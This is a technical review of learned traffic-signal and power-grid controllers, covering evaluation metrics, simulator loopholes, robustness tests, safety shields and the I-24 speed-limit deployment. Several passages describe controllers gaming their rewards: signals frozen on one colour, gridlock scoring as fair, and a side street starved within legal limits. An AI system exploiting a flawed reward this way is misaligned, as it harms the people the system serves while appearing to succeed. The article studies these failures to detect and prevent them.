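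Published studies use all three ways of counting. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (2022) defines average travel time over completed trips. *LibSignal* (2022), a software library for comparing signal controllers, counts the time each vehicle spends inside the network. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, measure travel time from each vehicle's scheduled departure and include vehicles that never enter. They warn that a controller can shorten travel time inside the network by admitting fewer vehicles.

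Their experiments simulated 21 junctions in Ingolstadt in SUMO, with 4,240 vehicles scheduled to depart over just under an hour and two accidents in each scenario. Detectors could cover up to 200 metres of each lane at the stop line, but 154 of the 158 lanes were shorter than that, with a median of 24 metres, so the lane counts missed cars queuing further back.

The researchers' own controller predicts traffic with a neural network and searches for the signal sequence with the lowest predicted cost. They tested it and max-pressure with and without a count of cars further back. These are averages over 25 runs:

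| Controller | Never entered | Still inside at the end | Completed in time | Travel time from scheduled departure (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure | 193 | 242 | 3,753 | 309.5 |
| Max-pressure, with cars further back | 15 | 335 | 3,840 | 268.2 |
| Planner without cars further back | 174 | 227 | 3,794 | 306.1 |
| Planner with cars further back | 12 | 219 | 3,958 | 232.8 |

Adding the missing cars to max-pressure let 178 more vehicles in, but only about half of them completed their trips in time, and the number still inside at the end rose by 93. A fair comparison therefore has to count blocked vehicles, but letting them in does not guarantee that the controller can serve them.

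### Has a policy learned to exploit these rules?

The studies show that a trained signal policy could exploit teleporting or blocked entry, but there seems to be no published case of one doing so. Max-pressure, the controller that left the most vehicles outside the Ingolstadt network, involves no learning. MPLight, which is learned but also relies on pressure, left 162 outside, while four other learned controllers left between 20 and 44 and fixed timings left 27. A measure that omits distant queues is enough to explain the high figures for max-pressure and MPLight.

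The planner comes closer to gaming, because when its objective left out distant queues, there were 161 more vehicles outside and journeys took 73 seconds longer. But the researchers also removed those queues from its inputs and predictions, so missing information may have caused part of the harm.

There is clearer evidence of policies that exploit a poorly designed reward in other ways. Laval and Zhou (2020), in *Congested Urban Networks Tend to Be Insensitive to Signal Settings*, trained a policy on one junction and copied it to every junction in a simulated street grid. The reward was the flow of vehicles through the junction, minus the flow that a longest-queue-first rule would achieve at the same traffic density. Where blocks were short relative to green times and 5 to 20% of drivers turned at each junction, some policies kept each signal on one colour permanently. Traffic flowed freely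 along some parallel streets and stood still on the others.

Average flow was higher than under longest-queue-first, although drivers on the streets held at red never moved. Laval and Zhou call the result impractical and don't describe it as reward hacking, but it fits the definition. The cause was a reward that covered only flow, not SUMO's accounting rules. The gain in flow also disappeared when at least 30% of drivers turned.

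Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, found a similar fault in a fairness score they had designed. The score penalized queues and differences in the number of vehicles served on each arm of a junction. A policy that gridlocked the junction scored better than a fair one because it served every arm equally badly. The researchers added a penalty for waiting time to close the loophole.

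### The same question for grid simulators

After each action, a grid simulator calculates the flow on every line. It usually starts from a guess at the voltages and corrects it repeatedly until supply and demand balance at every point. Sometimes the corrections never settle, either because no balanced state exists or because the first guess was poor. If the simulator then kept using the last valid result, a policy could gain by choosing actions that break the calculation, since an overloaded line would still be recorded at its earlier, lower load. Grid2Op instead ends the run when the calculation fails.

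A controller that loses reward at every step can sometimes score higher by ending the run early. Suppose operating costs give a reward of −0.5 per step in a week of 2,016 steps, and a blackout subtracts a further 300. Without discounting, finishing the week scores −1,008, while a blackout after ten steps scores −305. With a discount factor of 0.999, the full week is worth −433 and the early blackout about −302, so the blackout still scores higher. At 0.99, the full week is worth −50, and the penalty is large enough to make the blackout worse. Most of the successful contest entrants avoided the problem by giving a positive reward for ordinary steps. Like teleporting, this is a possible exploit, and there seem to be no reports of trained grid policies that use it.

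Fixed endings raise the same difficulty in traffic, because a queue left at the end of a run has no further effect on the reward. Laval and Zhou find it puzzling that researchers train signal controllers on separate runs when real traffic never stops. *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2026) makes leftover queues visible by reporting the share of trips completed and the waiting time per metre of lane. But the waiting time covers only cars on the simulated roads, so it omits those that couldn't enter.

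### Changed demand and accidents

Kwesiga and colleagues tested whether a policy can handle demand it was not trained on. They simulated a four-arm junction with eight movements and trained one policy on a single traffic pattern, A, and another on patterns A, B and C. They compared both with vehicle-actuated control whose timings they optimised separately for each test pattern, which gave it an advantage that a city's old timings might lack.

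On pattern A, both learned controllers reduced delay by 11 to 32% on every movement. On pattern D, the least similar to A, the first controller caused longer delays than conventional control for eastbound traffic, both turning left and going straight. The second still did better than conventional control on most movements. On pattern E, which resembled A more closely, both learned controllers did well except on one westbound movement.

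Varied training therefore helped without noticeably worsening results on pattern A, though learning took about 1,250 simulated hours instead of 500. The second controller's training also included a pattern closer to D. On the study's scale, where 0 means identical, D differs from A by 0.603 but from B by 0.349.

The second controller slightly increased the delay for two left turns, each used by 60 vehicles an hour. Kwesiga and colleagues attribute this to a reward based on total delay, which gives little weight to movements with few vehicles. More varied training would not necessarily fix that, and it can reduce performance. In van der Sar and colleagues' grid experiments, controllers trained with line failures did worse when no lines failed.

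Accidents can reverse the ranking of traffic controllers. Nguyen and colleagues also tested controllers on a grid of 16 junctions, where IDQN, a learned controller trained without accidents, usually did well. In one mild scenario, the average travel time was 149 seconds with IDQN, 163 with max-pressure and 292 with fixed timings. When an accident closed a road completely until the end of the run, the average was 573 seconds with IDQN, 282 with max-pressure and 349 with fixed timings.

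Training with accidents did not reliably help. The researchers trained each of five learned controllers both with and without accidents and kept the version with the shorter average travel time in the tests. The version trained without accidents did better for four of the five controllers on the grid, but the version trained with them did better for four of the five in Ingolstadt.

### Noisy sensors and unfamiliar drivers

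Al Rafi and colleagues ran a much larger test of transfer, with 33 kinds of mismatch on ten road networks from the United States, Germany and China. They trained controllers in a fast simulator called CityFlow and tested them in SUMO, which represented the real system. First they adjusted the two simulators until each trained controller's travel times in them differed by no more than 19 seconds. Then they introduced one kind of mismatch at a time, except in a few settings that combined sensor faults.

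One mismatch was random error in the vehicle counts. The table gives average travel times in SUMO for a standard learned controller when these errors had a standard deviation of 3 or 20.

| Network | No error (s) | Error of 3 (s) | Error of 20 (s) | Fixed timings (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne, one junction | 55 | 56 | 63 | 114 |
| Ingolstadt, one junction | 36 | 40 | 42 | 54 |
| Tempe, one junction | 151 | 157 | 227 | 198 |
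| Ingolstadt, seven junctions | 83 | 251 | 497 | 107 |
| Bullhead City, one junction | 127 | 369 | 1,285 | 183 |

The same error that hardly mattered in Cologne brought the junction in Bullhead City close to gridlock, so robustness at one junction is weak evidence of robustness at another. The effects of remedies also varied by junction. Training with randomly corrupted readings cut the worst travel-time result in Bullhead City from 1,285 to 133 seconds, but raised travel time at the single Ingolstadt junction from 40 to 108 seconds under the smaller error.

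The benchmark's queue figures also show how a log can mislead. At the single Ingolstadt junction, the average queue rose from 14 to 81 vehicles between the smallest and largest errors, while travel time rose by only 2 seconds and the junction served about the same number of vehicles. The actual queue almost certainly didn't grow sixfold. A likely explanation is that the program computed the average from the corrupted readings. If it also replaced negative readings with zero, random errors would push the average up.

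Complete sensor failure is common on real roads. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which 25% reported no data at all and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average. In the benchmark, a failed detector reports zero for the whole run, so a full lane looks empty. Failed detectors typically reduced performance less than noise or a short detection range did, but on some networks even the best remedy performed worse than no remedy.

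Delayed actions reduced performance the most. The simulator applied each requested signal change 20 to 60 seconds late, as some real controllers do when they show drivers a countdown. Methods that predicted the traffic at the moment the change would take effect recovered most of the lost performance, while training with the delay alone recovered little.

The researchers also changed driving behaviour. In the snow setting, cars accelerated at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 2.6 and kept longer gaps. The remedies for these changes helped on average but failed on some networks. One remedy adjusts simulated actions to reproduce the real traffic's response, and its basic version recovered almost nothing.

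Even without any added mismatch, the two simulators could give very different results. At a junction in Hangzhou, travel time under the trained controller was 114 seconds in both, but under fixed timings it was 552 seconds in CityFlow and 277 in SUMO. Al Rafi and colleagues had not matched the simulators for fixed timings, and they attribute such differences to congestion. Similarly, a simulator that reproduces a city's traffic under the present signal plan may predict traffic poorly under a new controller.

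These results come from a single training seed, and the "real" street is also simulated. Researchers have measured the gap between simulated and real traffic on the I-24 motorway, but such data are scarce.

### Gridlock gives a controller little to learn from

Laval and Zhou's results suggest that training mainly on the worst congestion can backfire, even though that is where the city needs help. In their street grid, once vehicles filled more than about three-quarters of the road space, the choice of signal policy hardly affected the average flow. Picking the green at random moved as many vehicles as serving the longest queue, because a green light lets few cars through when the roads ahead are full.

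Each policy was trained at a fixed density and checked on two easy cases, in which one pair of opposite approaches is full and the other is empty. Policies trained in light traffic learned to serve the full pair. Policies trained with at least 70% of the road space occupied did not learn this and tended to give green to the shorter queue. Starting from a good policy generally didn't help, because further training in congestion made it worse. Training a neural network on the correct answers to only the two easy cases produced a policy close to the best available.

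This is a failure to learn, because an agent can learn almost nothing when every action earns nearly the same reward. Laval and Zhou recommend training only in free-flowing traffic. Kwesiga and colleagues advise varying the demand, which a designer can still do widely while leaving out gridlock. In their study, demand never exceeded the junction's capacity by more than 5%.

Laval and Zhou's network is also unusually uniform, with drivers who turn at random and traffic spread evenly. In a real city, traffic may jam in one district while still flowing on the roads leading to it, and signals on those roads can limit how many cars enter. The finding doesn't rule out this kind of control.

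### Tests before approval

An approver can run most of the following tests in the simulator that the designers used for training.

| Test | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|
| Account for every scheduled vehicle | Simulator loopholes |
| Log measures that are not in the reward | Gaming |
| Report the worst approach and the longest wait | Neglect that an average hides |
| Try unseen demand, accidents and failed sensors | Distribution shift |
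| Compare with a well-tuned conventional controller | Failure to learn |
| Vary network size and training time | Gaming that only a more capable policy finds |
| Repeat the tests in a second simulator | Dependence on one simulator's rules or traffic model |

**Vehicle accounts.** The approver should first account for every scheduled vehicle, because the other tests rely on these counts. The vehicles that finished, were still inside, never entered or disappeared should add up to the number scheduled. In SUMO, the approver should switch off teleporting and the deletion of waiting vehicles, and include unfinished and undeparted trips in the output. Delay should count from the scheduled departure. Nguyen and colleagues point out that measuring delay only until the end of a run still favours controllers that leave more people unserved, because the rest of those people's waiting time isn't counted.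 Running the simulation with no new arrivals until the roads clear avoids this.

Sometimes teleporting has to stay on, because SUMO's lane-changing model can lock two cars together. In the thread *Are the data contains "Teleporting Vehicle" Trust-able?* on the Eclipse SUMO mailing list, a member of a project simulating Berlin offers a rule of thumb that teleports aren't a worry if they affect fewer than 1 in 250 vehicles. For the 4,240 vehicles in Ingolstadt, that would allow 16. But those 16 could be all the traffic on a small side road, so the approver should count teleports separately for each road.

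*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a way to document reinforcement learning systems, in which designers list the measures they monitor but do not reward. Its traffic example includes the longest time any vehicle spends in the region. Whoever approves the controller should compute these measures from the simulator's true vehicle positions, since the controller's own readings may be wrong. Reporting the measures separately for each approach road shows whether traffic on one road gets worse while the others improve.

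Tests should include conditions the controller did not see in training, with different turning shares as well as different total traffic. To test sensor faults, the approver can make one detector at a time report zero and check whether any approach stops getting a green light, then make a quarter of the detectors fail at once. The approver should test the conventional controller with the same faults.

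The conventional controller's timings should suit each test pattern, as in Kwesiga and colleagues' study. Fixed greens of 30 seconds, which Nguyen and colleagues included as one baseline, are easier to beat. The comparison should cover the reward as written as well as the delays. The tests should concentrate on demand from about half of capacity to slightly above capacity, because minimum green times largely determine the signals in lighter traffic, and a bad controller can look as good as any other in gridlock.

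The designers should train networks of several sizes and save each policy at regular intervals. The approver then plots the reward and the outside measures for every saved policy, because harmful behaviour can appear suddenly as networks grow, as it did in the merging experiments. Training each size several times would show whether a good result was luck.

The approver should also settle which policy will be installed before the final tests. For most mismatches, Al Rafi and colleagues report the average of the five best saved versions from up to 100 evaluations, but a city installs only one. If the designers pick that version by its test results, the approver needs to judge it on traffic patterns that those tests didn't use.

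## Keeping a learning controller within safe limits

Many learning algorithms explore by picking a random action in some share of decisions. At a junction with a decision every 5 seconds, a share of 5% means 36 random choices an hour, and the share is usually much higher early in training. The signal equipment would still block conflicting greens, so the main harm would be delay. Some greens would end just as a queue began to move, and others would go to an empty road.

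The harm could be worse on a power grid. With a decision every five minutes, the same share means about 14 random switching actions a day. Malik tested a program that chose actions at random on a simulated grid of 14 substations. A safety guard, which is fixed logic outside the policy, blocked or replaced dangerous actions. With the guard, the program kept the power on for an average of 102 steps, or eight and a half hours.

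A controller may keep causing harm after learning seems to have finished, so a levelled-off reward curve does not show that dangerous actions have stopped. In a small grid world with lava, described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unguarded program reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### Avoiding trials on the live system

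Engineers can train the policy in a simulator or on records of past operation, or let it explore only within limits they have shown to be safe.

Engineers can freeze the policy after training it in a simulator, so that it takes no trial actions in service. But a frozen policy keeps every fault it learned in the simulator, and it doesn't adapt when traffic changes, for example after a new supermarket opens. They then have to retrain it and repeat the approval tests.

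Learning from records also avoids live trials, and some power plants run on policies trained this way. The difficulty is that training tends to overestimate actions that the records don't contain. Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s, by moving it towards

r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. The maximum covers every possible action, including those that nobody tried.

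Suppose four stages are equally good, each with a true value of −100. The records cover only one, which the network estimates correctly. It estimates each of the others at −90 or −110 with equal chance. At least one of these estimates is −90 in seven cases out of eight, so the largest of the four averages −91.25. The algorithm therefore usually selects a stage because its value is overestimated, then uses that inflated value to estimate the values of earlier decisions. If the same error arises at every step and γ is 0.99, the overestimate can grow to almost 100 times its original size.

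A controller learning on the street would try the overrated stage, get less reward than expected and lower its estimate. A controller learning only from records can't make that correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) mentions a partial remedy, which is to train two networks and use the lower of their estimates. Designers can also penalise the policy for straying from the recorded actions, but that limits how far it can improve on the old plan. If the old plan gave the side street 15 seconds of green every morning, its records contain little evidence about what 25 seconds would do.

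Limiting exploration poses a similar problem, because someone has to know which actions are safe before the controller tries them. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) proposes a cautious guard for permanent use that treats any action missing from its data as a violation. Because this guard would prevent exploration, the method uses a more permissive one during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its guard as new data arrive and acknowledges a trade-off between safety and exploration.

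Many guards also tolerate a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* uses a model to calculate the risk of each action and blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold. A few violations remained at thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. If every action carried an independent risk of 0.1%, a grid controller acting every five minutes would break a limit about twice a week.

### From the policy's choice to the lights

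At a signalised junction, the policy requests a stage and other equipment turns the request into red, yellow and green lights. *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2022) describes this arrangement for a junction in Lemgo, Germany, modelled in SUMO. The junction has eight stages, including one that is red on all sides. The policy can't request priority greens for conflicting movements because no stage contains them.

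The controller must also follow rules on the order and timing of stages. A stage in which pedestrians cross must last at least 10 seconds. A change from east–west to north–south traffic must go through the all-red stage, which lasts more than 6 seconds. Müller and Sabatelli represent these rules as a map of permitted changes, some of which become available only after a minimum time. Staying in a stage counts as a change from that stage to itself, which is permitted only until the stage reaches its maximum time.

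Engineers can apply the rules before or after the policy chooses an action. If they apply them afterwards, a safety layer checks each action the policy requests. When a request breaks a rule, the lights stay as they are, or move to the next stage if the current one has reached its maximum duration.

In the second arrangement, called action masking, the program removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. If π(a) is the probability the policy gives to action a, and m(a) is 1 for permitted actions and 0 for the rest, the new probability is

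m(a)π(a) ÷ Σ m(b)π(b),

where the sum covers all actions b. If the policy gives three stages probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is forbidden, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

Müller and Sabatelli trained five controllers with a safety layer and five with masking. Two of those with a safety layer got stuck on poor policies, but none of those with masking did. They attribute this to the masked controllers having fewer actions to explore. Both arrangements enforce the same rules, so masking made learning easier without making the junction any safer.

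A penalty in training is weaker than either arrangement. Satheesh and Powell average violations of their green-time limit over the 12 lights at each junction. One light in permanent violation therefore counts as a violation rate of only 8%, whereas a mask would prevent the violation every time.

### A guard that simulates each action

The effect of switching a line on a power grid depends on the load elsewhere, so fixed rules are not enough. Malik's guard therefore simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed a loading limit. The paper gives this limit as 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another. It also describes two responses to a rejected action, finding the closest safe alternative or doing nothing.

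Malik trained the policies on the 14-substation grid and compared a single policy with a two-level one, in which a higher level proposes broad changes and a lower level carries them out. A figure of 200 steps means the controller completed every run.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Single policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
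| Normal operation | Single policy with guard | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
| Forced line outage | Single policy | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Forced line outage | Single policy with guard | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Forced line outage | Two levels with guard | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger, unseen grid | Single policy | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger, unseen grid | Guard without two levels | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger, unseen grid | Two levels without guard | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
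| Larger, unseen grid | Two levels with guard | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After an outage, the guard tripled the single policy's survival time, but the average peak loading was still 1.14, well above the limit the guard was meant to enforce. This is likely because doing nothing after a line fails can also leave an overload, and in that case a guard that falls back on doing nothing has no safe option.

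It is less clear why the two-level controller did so well. Its guard blocked only one action every four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy. Malik did not report results for the two-level policy without a guard in the outage test. The appendix also describes the lower level as the guard itself, so it is unclear what the "two levels without guard" version consisted of.

On the larger grid, every version survived all its runs, and the single unguarded policy's peak loading was within 0.01 of the full system's. This test gives little support to Malik's conclusion that single policies are insufficient. The paper's figures are averages of five runs unless it states otherwise, and five runs without a failure are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. In another test on an unfamiliar grid, the full system averaged 190 steps, so some of its runs ended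 early.

### Safe now, unsafe later

Malik acknowledges that looking one step ahead can miss overloads that develop slowly. Hao and colleagues note more generally that a system can be within every limit now and still be heading for a violation that its controller will not prevent. Markgraf and colleagues therefore call an action safe only if some sequence of later actions can keep the system within its limits from then on.

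A guard on a learning controller must look far enough ahead for its intervention to take effect. Suppose a room warms by 0.2°C a minute after a chiller stops, and a restarted chiller takes 15 minutes to have any effect. The room will warm by 3°C during the restart, so to stay within a 27°C limit, the chiller must restart by the time the room reaches 24°C. A guard that looks only one minute ahead would step in at about 26.8°C, and the room would then reach 29.8°C. A longer forecast solves this, but it takes more computation and depends more heavily on the guard's model of the building.

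### Collisions at simulated junctions

Malik prefers a safe architecture to a refined reward, but he did not vary the reward in his study. A traffic study compared using a guard to adding a safety term to the reward, with the same safety rules for both.

In *SafeLight*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2022) simulated junctions where drivers may turn left across oncoming traffic when they see a gap. Signal equipment permits this, but it can be dangerous. Under one of the guidelines the researchers used, such turns are unsafe if the 85th-percentile speed of oncoming traffic is above 45 mph. To get enough collisions to count, the researchers made simulated drivers more likely to ignore vehicles already in the junction. The collision figures are therefore useful for comparing methods, but not for estimating how often real collisions would happen.

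One method filtered the policy's actions and turned the left-turn light red whenever the rules judged the turn unsafe. Another penalised the policy in its reward for departing from the rules. A third put the penalty in the loss, the error that training minimises. These are averages over ten runs at an invented junction:

| Controller | Average delay | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no safety measure | 10.66 | 24.5 |
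| Fixed timings | 27.38 | 7.0 |
| Learned, with action filter | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| Learned, with safety term in reward | 16.60 | 0.0 |
| Learned, with safety term in loss | 13.07 | 3.8 |
| Learned, with an earlier weighted reward | 20.02 | 0.8 |

The learned controller without a safety measure had the shortest delays but three and a half times as many collisions as fixed timings, even though it showed only legal stages. The filter and the reward term did about equally well. The table lists a different algorithm for the controller without a safety measure, which may account for part of the gap. In separate tests, adding the filter to a learner reduced its collisions by 94% at an invented junction and 86% at a real one in Cologne.

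These results don't support a general preference for architecture over reward design. The reward term worked because it contained good rules. The earlier weighted reward did well when the order of stages was fixed but badly when the controller could choose any stage. The filter's main advantage is that it works from the first decision, while a controller has to learn from a penalty. This matters most if the controller is learning on a live street.

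Du and colleagues also investigated why the filter failed to prevent some collisions. In one case, a car turned left on green while an oncoming car entered on yellow. In another, a car that had entered on yellow was still in the junction when the lights changed. The filter did not intervene because its rules covered left turns but not the length of the yellow light.

Other studies count near misses instead of collisions. Mirbakhsh and Azizi (2024), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal's Safety and Efficiency Improvement by Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count a conflict when a car would hit the one ahead within three seconds if both kept their present speeds. They rewarded a simulated controller for fewer conflicts as well as shorter waits and lower emissions. Conflicts fell by more than 16%, while waits were only 0.64% longer than under a controller trained for efficiency alone.

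Conflict counts can also be misleading. In *Exploring the impact of traffic signal control and connected and automated vehicles* (2024), a learned controller reduced rear-end conflicts from 2,582 under fixed timings to 592. Conflicts between crossing vehicles, which can lead to side-on crashes, fell only from 253 to 225. The total therefore fell by 71%, but crossing conflicts fell by just 11%. A controller rewarded only for avoiding rear-end conflicts could also hold all traffic at red, since stationary cars never close in on each other.

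### Gaming within the permitted set

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a controller can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward.

Suppose 1,000 cars an hour use a two-lane main road and 150 use a one-lane side street. The reward penalises delay only on the main road, where the city has detectors. The street equipment ensures that each side-street green lasts at least 7 seconds, that each side-street red lasts no more than 120 seconds, and that each change includes 5 seconds of clearance. Cars arrive at a steady rate, and on green one car leaves each lane every two seconds.

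The policy earns the most reward by making the side street wait the full 120 seconds and then giving it the shortest legal green. The table compares this with a more balanced plan.

| | Balanced plan | Reward-maximising policy |
|---|---|---|
| Side street red, then green | 75 s, 15 s | 120 s, 7 s |
| Average delay on the main road | 4.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Cars the side street can release | 280 an hour | 85 an hour |
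| Average wait on the side street, first hour's arrivals | 34 s | 23 minutes |

The reward-maximising policy cuts main-road delay by two-thirds without breaking any rules. But only three side-street cars get through on each green, while more than five arrive in each cycle. After an hour, 65 cars are waiting, and the last to arrive will wait 46 minutes. The limit on red time caps the wait only for the car at the front of the queue, so those further back may have to wait through repeated reds.

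The city could add a rule that the side-street green must continue until the queue clears, up to 15 seconds. Even with 120 seconds of red, about 187 cars an hour could leave the side street, and the average wait would be around a minute. The rule works, but someone had to think of it, and a growing list of such rules becomes another specification that can leave something out.

Müller and Sabatelli found a milder version of this problem in Lemgo. During training, some controllers ended the east–west green, held all sides at red for a few seconds, then gave east–west green again because new cars had arrived there. North–south drivers saw the other traffic stop and then start again. The sequence was legal and may have earned the most reward, but the researchers thought it would cause stress, so they added rules against it to the mask.

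Pedestrians also waited longer under the first mask. Across the best three controllers in each group, the longest pedestrian wait averaged 18.7 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds under the safety layer, while vehicle waits became shorter. Müller and Sabatelli conclude that these controllers had learned to favour vehicles because doing so earned more reward. Pedestrian waiting had a quarter of the weight of vehicle waiting in the reward, so the controllers may simply have been following the designers' priorities. With the extra rules, the longest pedestrian wait fell to an average of 14.8 seconds and the total reward dropped slightly.

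### Policies that rely on the guard

A policy trained behind a guard may never learn why the guard blocks certain actions. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a game where two snakes compete for apples. When the researchers removed the guard after training, the player trained without one outperformed all those trained with one, even those that had lost 100 points for each blocked action during training. The researchers suggest that this deduction punishes an early step that might lead to a crash, which makes it harder to learn what causes the crash itself.

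Markgraf and colleagues analyse a related problem they call action aliasing. Suppose a cooling guard allows chilled water no colder than 6°C and raises any lower request to that limit. Requests for 5°C and −10°C then produce the same result and reward, so the policy gets no signal that one is much further outside the limit. That difference matters if the guard fails. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. They report that controllers trained with this penalty often outperform those trained with a constant penalty or none.

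*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that a controller's reliance on its guard is harmless if the guard is always on. Minimum green times enforced by a signal cabinet are close to always on, but a grid guard that must simulate every action can respond late or fail to reach an answer. If engineers plan to remove a guard after training, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) recommends gradually reducing the share of decisions it applies to, because policies rely too heavily on a guard that is removed suddenly. Engineers should do this in a simulator, since some unsafe actions will get through.

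For most infrastructure, it makes sense to train with the guard that will be used in service, because the policy then learns which actions are available. Engineers can measure how much the policy relies on the guard by switching it off in the simulator and counting violations. A low number of blocked actions, which Malik treats as a sign that a policy has learned safe behaviour, is weaker evidence, because the policy in the side-street example would trigger no blocks.

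### When the guard is wrong

A guard that predicts the effects of actions needs a model, and errors in that model can lead the guard to approve unsafe actions or block safe ones. If a grid guard underestimates wind output near a congested line, it may predict a loading of 0.97 and approve an action that leads to 1.02. If it overestimates wind output, it may block the one action that would have relieved the line. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that wrongly blocking actions can rule out the best safe one. Malik's tests can't measure how much such errors matter, because his guard makes its predictions with the same simulator that the tests use as the grid. He says a real grid would need fast, reliable approximations or conservative ones.

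Engineers can set the limit lower to allow for prediction errors. Lowering it from 0.98 to 0.93 allows for predictions that are up to 0.05 too low, but it also leaves some line capacity unused and blocks more harmless actions.

Some guards learn their model of the system from data. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) describes one whose guarantee holds only for the learned model, so its safety in the real system depends on the model's accuracy. Without prior training, the guard also can't recognise unsafe situations until the controller has entered them, so on a live grid it could not prevent the first ones.

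*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) describes a guard that can override a traffic signal controller to balance the queues, with a penalty for each override. The guard predicts arrivals from a model of the junction. An accident on a nearby highway can make that model wrong, and the guard then overrides the controller without good reason. To correct this, the method keeps counts of observed traffic and uses them to recalculate the guard at regular intervals.

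Suppose the model starts by treating "a car arrives" and "no car arrives" as equally likely, with a count of 1 for each. If cars arrive in 18 of the next 20 intervals, the counts become 19 and 3, and the estimated chance of an arrival rises to 86%. But with plain counts, a long history slows adaptation. If cars arrived in 20% of the first 10,000 intervals and then in 80% of the next 720, the estimate would rise only to 24%. At 5 seconds per interval, those 720 intervals would last an hour.

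An updated guard also differs from the one the city approved, so the city has to assess the updating method. It should also set limits that updates can't change, such as minimum green times and clearance times.

### Using guards alongside other checks

A guard can be worth having even if it doesn't stop gaming. In the side-street example, a policy with no limit on red time would never give the side street a green light, whereas the guarded policy lets through 85 cars an hour. Service on the side street is still very bad, but the city has more time to notice the faulty reward and fix it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* accordingly recommends combining constraints with methods that deal with a faulty reward.

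The guard's log can help engineers detect gaming if it records how close each decision comes to a limit as well as which actions were blocked. In the example, every side-street red would last exactly 120 seconds and every green exactly 7. Legitimate causes such as heavy traffic on the main road can also produce this pattern, so engineers should compare it with the queues and with the old plan's record under similar demand.

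Engineers can test their checks by planting a fault. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* builds a known gap between the reward and the true objective into its simulation to measure exactly how much a remedy helps. For a junction, engineers could deliberately leave the side street out of the reward, train a policy with the real guard in place, and see whether their monitoring raises an alarm before the queue reaches the next junction.

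## What road deployments show

Since 8 March 2024, a learned policy has set the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 (I-24), a motorway that leads into Nashville, Tennessee. The limits appear on 67 gantries about half a mile apart and can change every 30 seconds. They are mainly meant to slow drivers gradually before they reach a queue, so that fewer run into the back of it. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system made about 35 million decisions in its first six months, affecting 28 million trips.

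### The reward on I-24

Each gantry shows a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The same neural network sets the limit at every gantry, based on the speed and density of traffic near that gantry and near the next one upstream, and on the limit chosen at the next gantry downstream. The network therefore sets the limits in order, starting with the gantry furthest downstream.

Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, give the reward for each gantry as a weighted sum of three parts.

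| Part | Weight | How a gantry earns or loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 0.2 | Loses 10 if traffic there moves at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything but 30 |
| Safety | 0.3 | Earns a bonus for stepping limits down correctly; loses 4 or more if its limit is over 10 mph higher than the next one downstream |
| Mobility | 0.5 | Earns between 0 and 1, rising with the actual speed of traffic up to 70 mph |

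Only the mobility part of the reward depends directly on how well traffic moves, and no part includes crashes. The other two parts compare the signs with the traffic or with each other, so a policy could get the maximum score on both even if every driver ignored the signs.

The safety bonus also favours the steepest slowdown the rules allow. A gantry earns it by showing 50 when the next gantry ahead shows 40, 60 when it shows 50, or 70 when it shows 60 or 70. With gantries half a mile apart, a driver approaching a queue sees 60, 50 and 40 in the mile and a half before the first 30. A gentler slowdown might be safer but would earn fewer bonuses.

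The researchers trained the policy in a commercial traffic simulator, on a seven-mile stretch with eight controlled gantries and a busy on-ramp that caused a queue. They assumed only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, because they expected low compliance around Nashville. Obedient drivers also slow those behind them, so more than 5% would in effect keep to the limit. The researchers then tested the policy on a simulated 17-mile road with 34 gantries, running each controller ten times at each level of compliance.

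| Drivers obeying | Controller | Variation in speed | Longest queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No variable limits | 0.43 | 4.8 |
| 5% | Rule-based | 0.17 | 7.2 |
| 5% | Learned | 0.18 | 6.2 |
| 50% | No variable limits | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| 50% | Rule-based | 0.15 | 8.7 |
| 50% | Learned | 0.15 | 3.6 |
| 100% | No variable limits | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| 100% | Rule-based | 0.14 | 11.9 |
| 100% | Learned | 0.15 | 6.5 |

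(Queue lengths are presumably in miles. Variation in speed compares neighbouring sensors and stands in for crash risk.)

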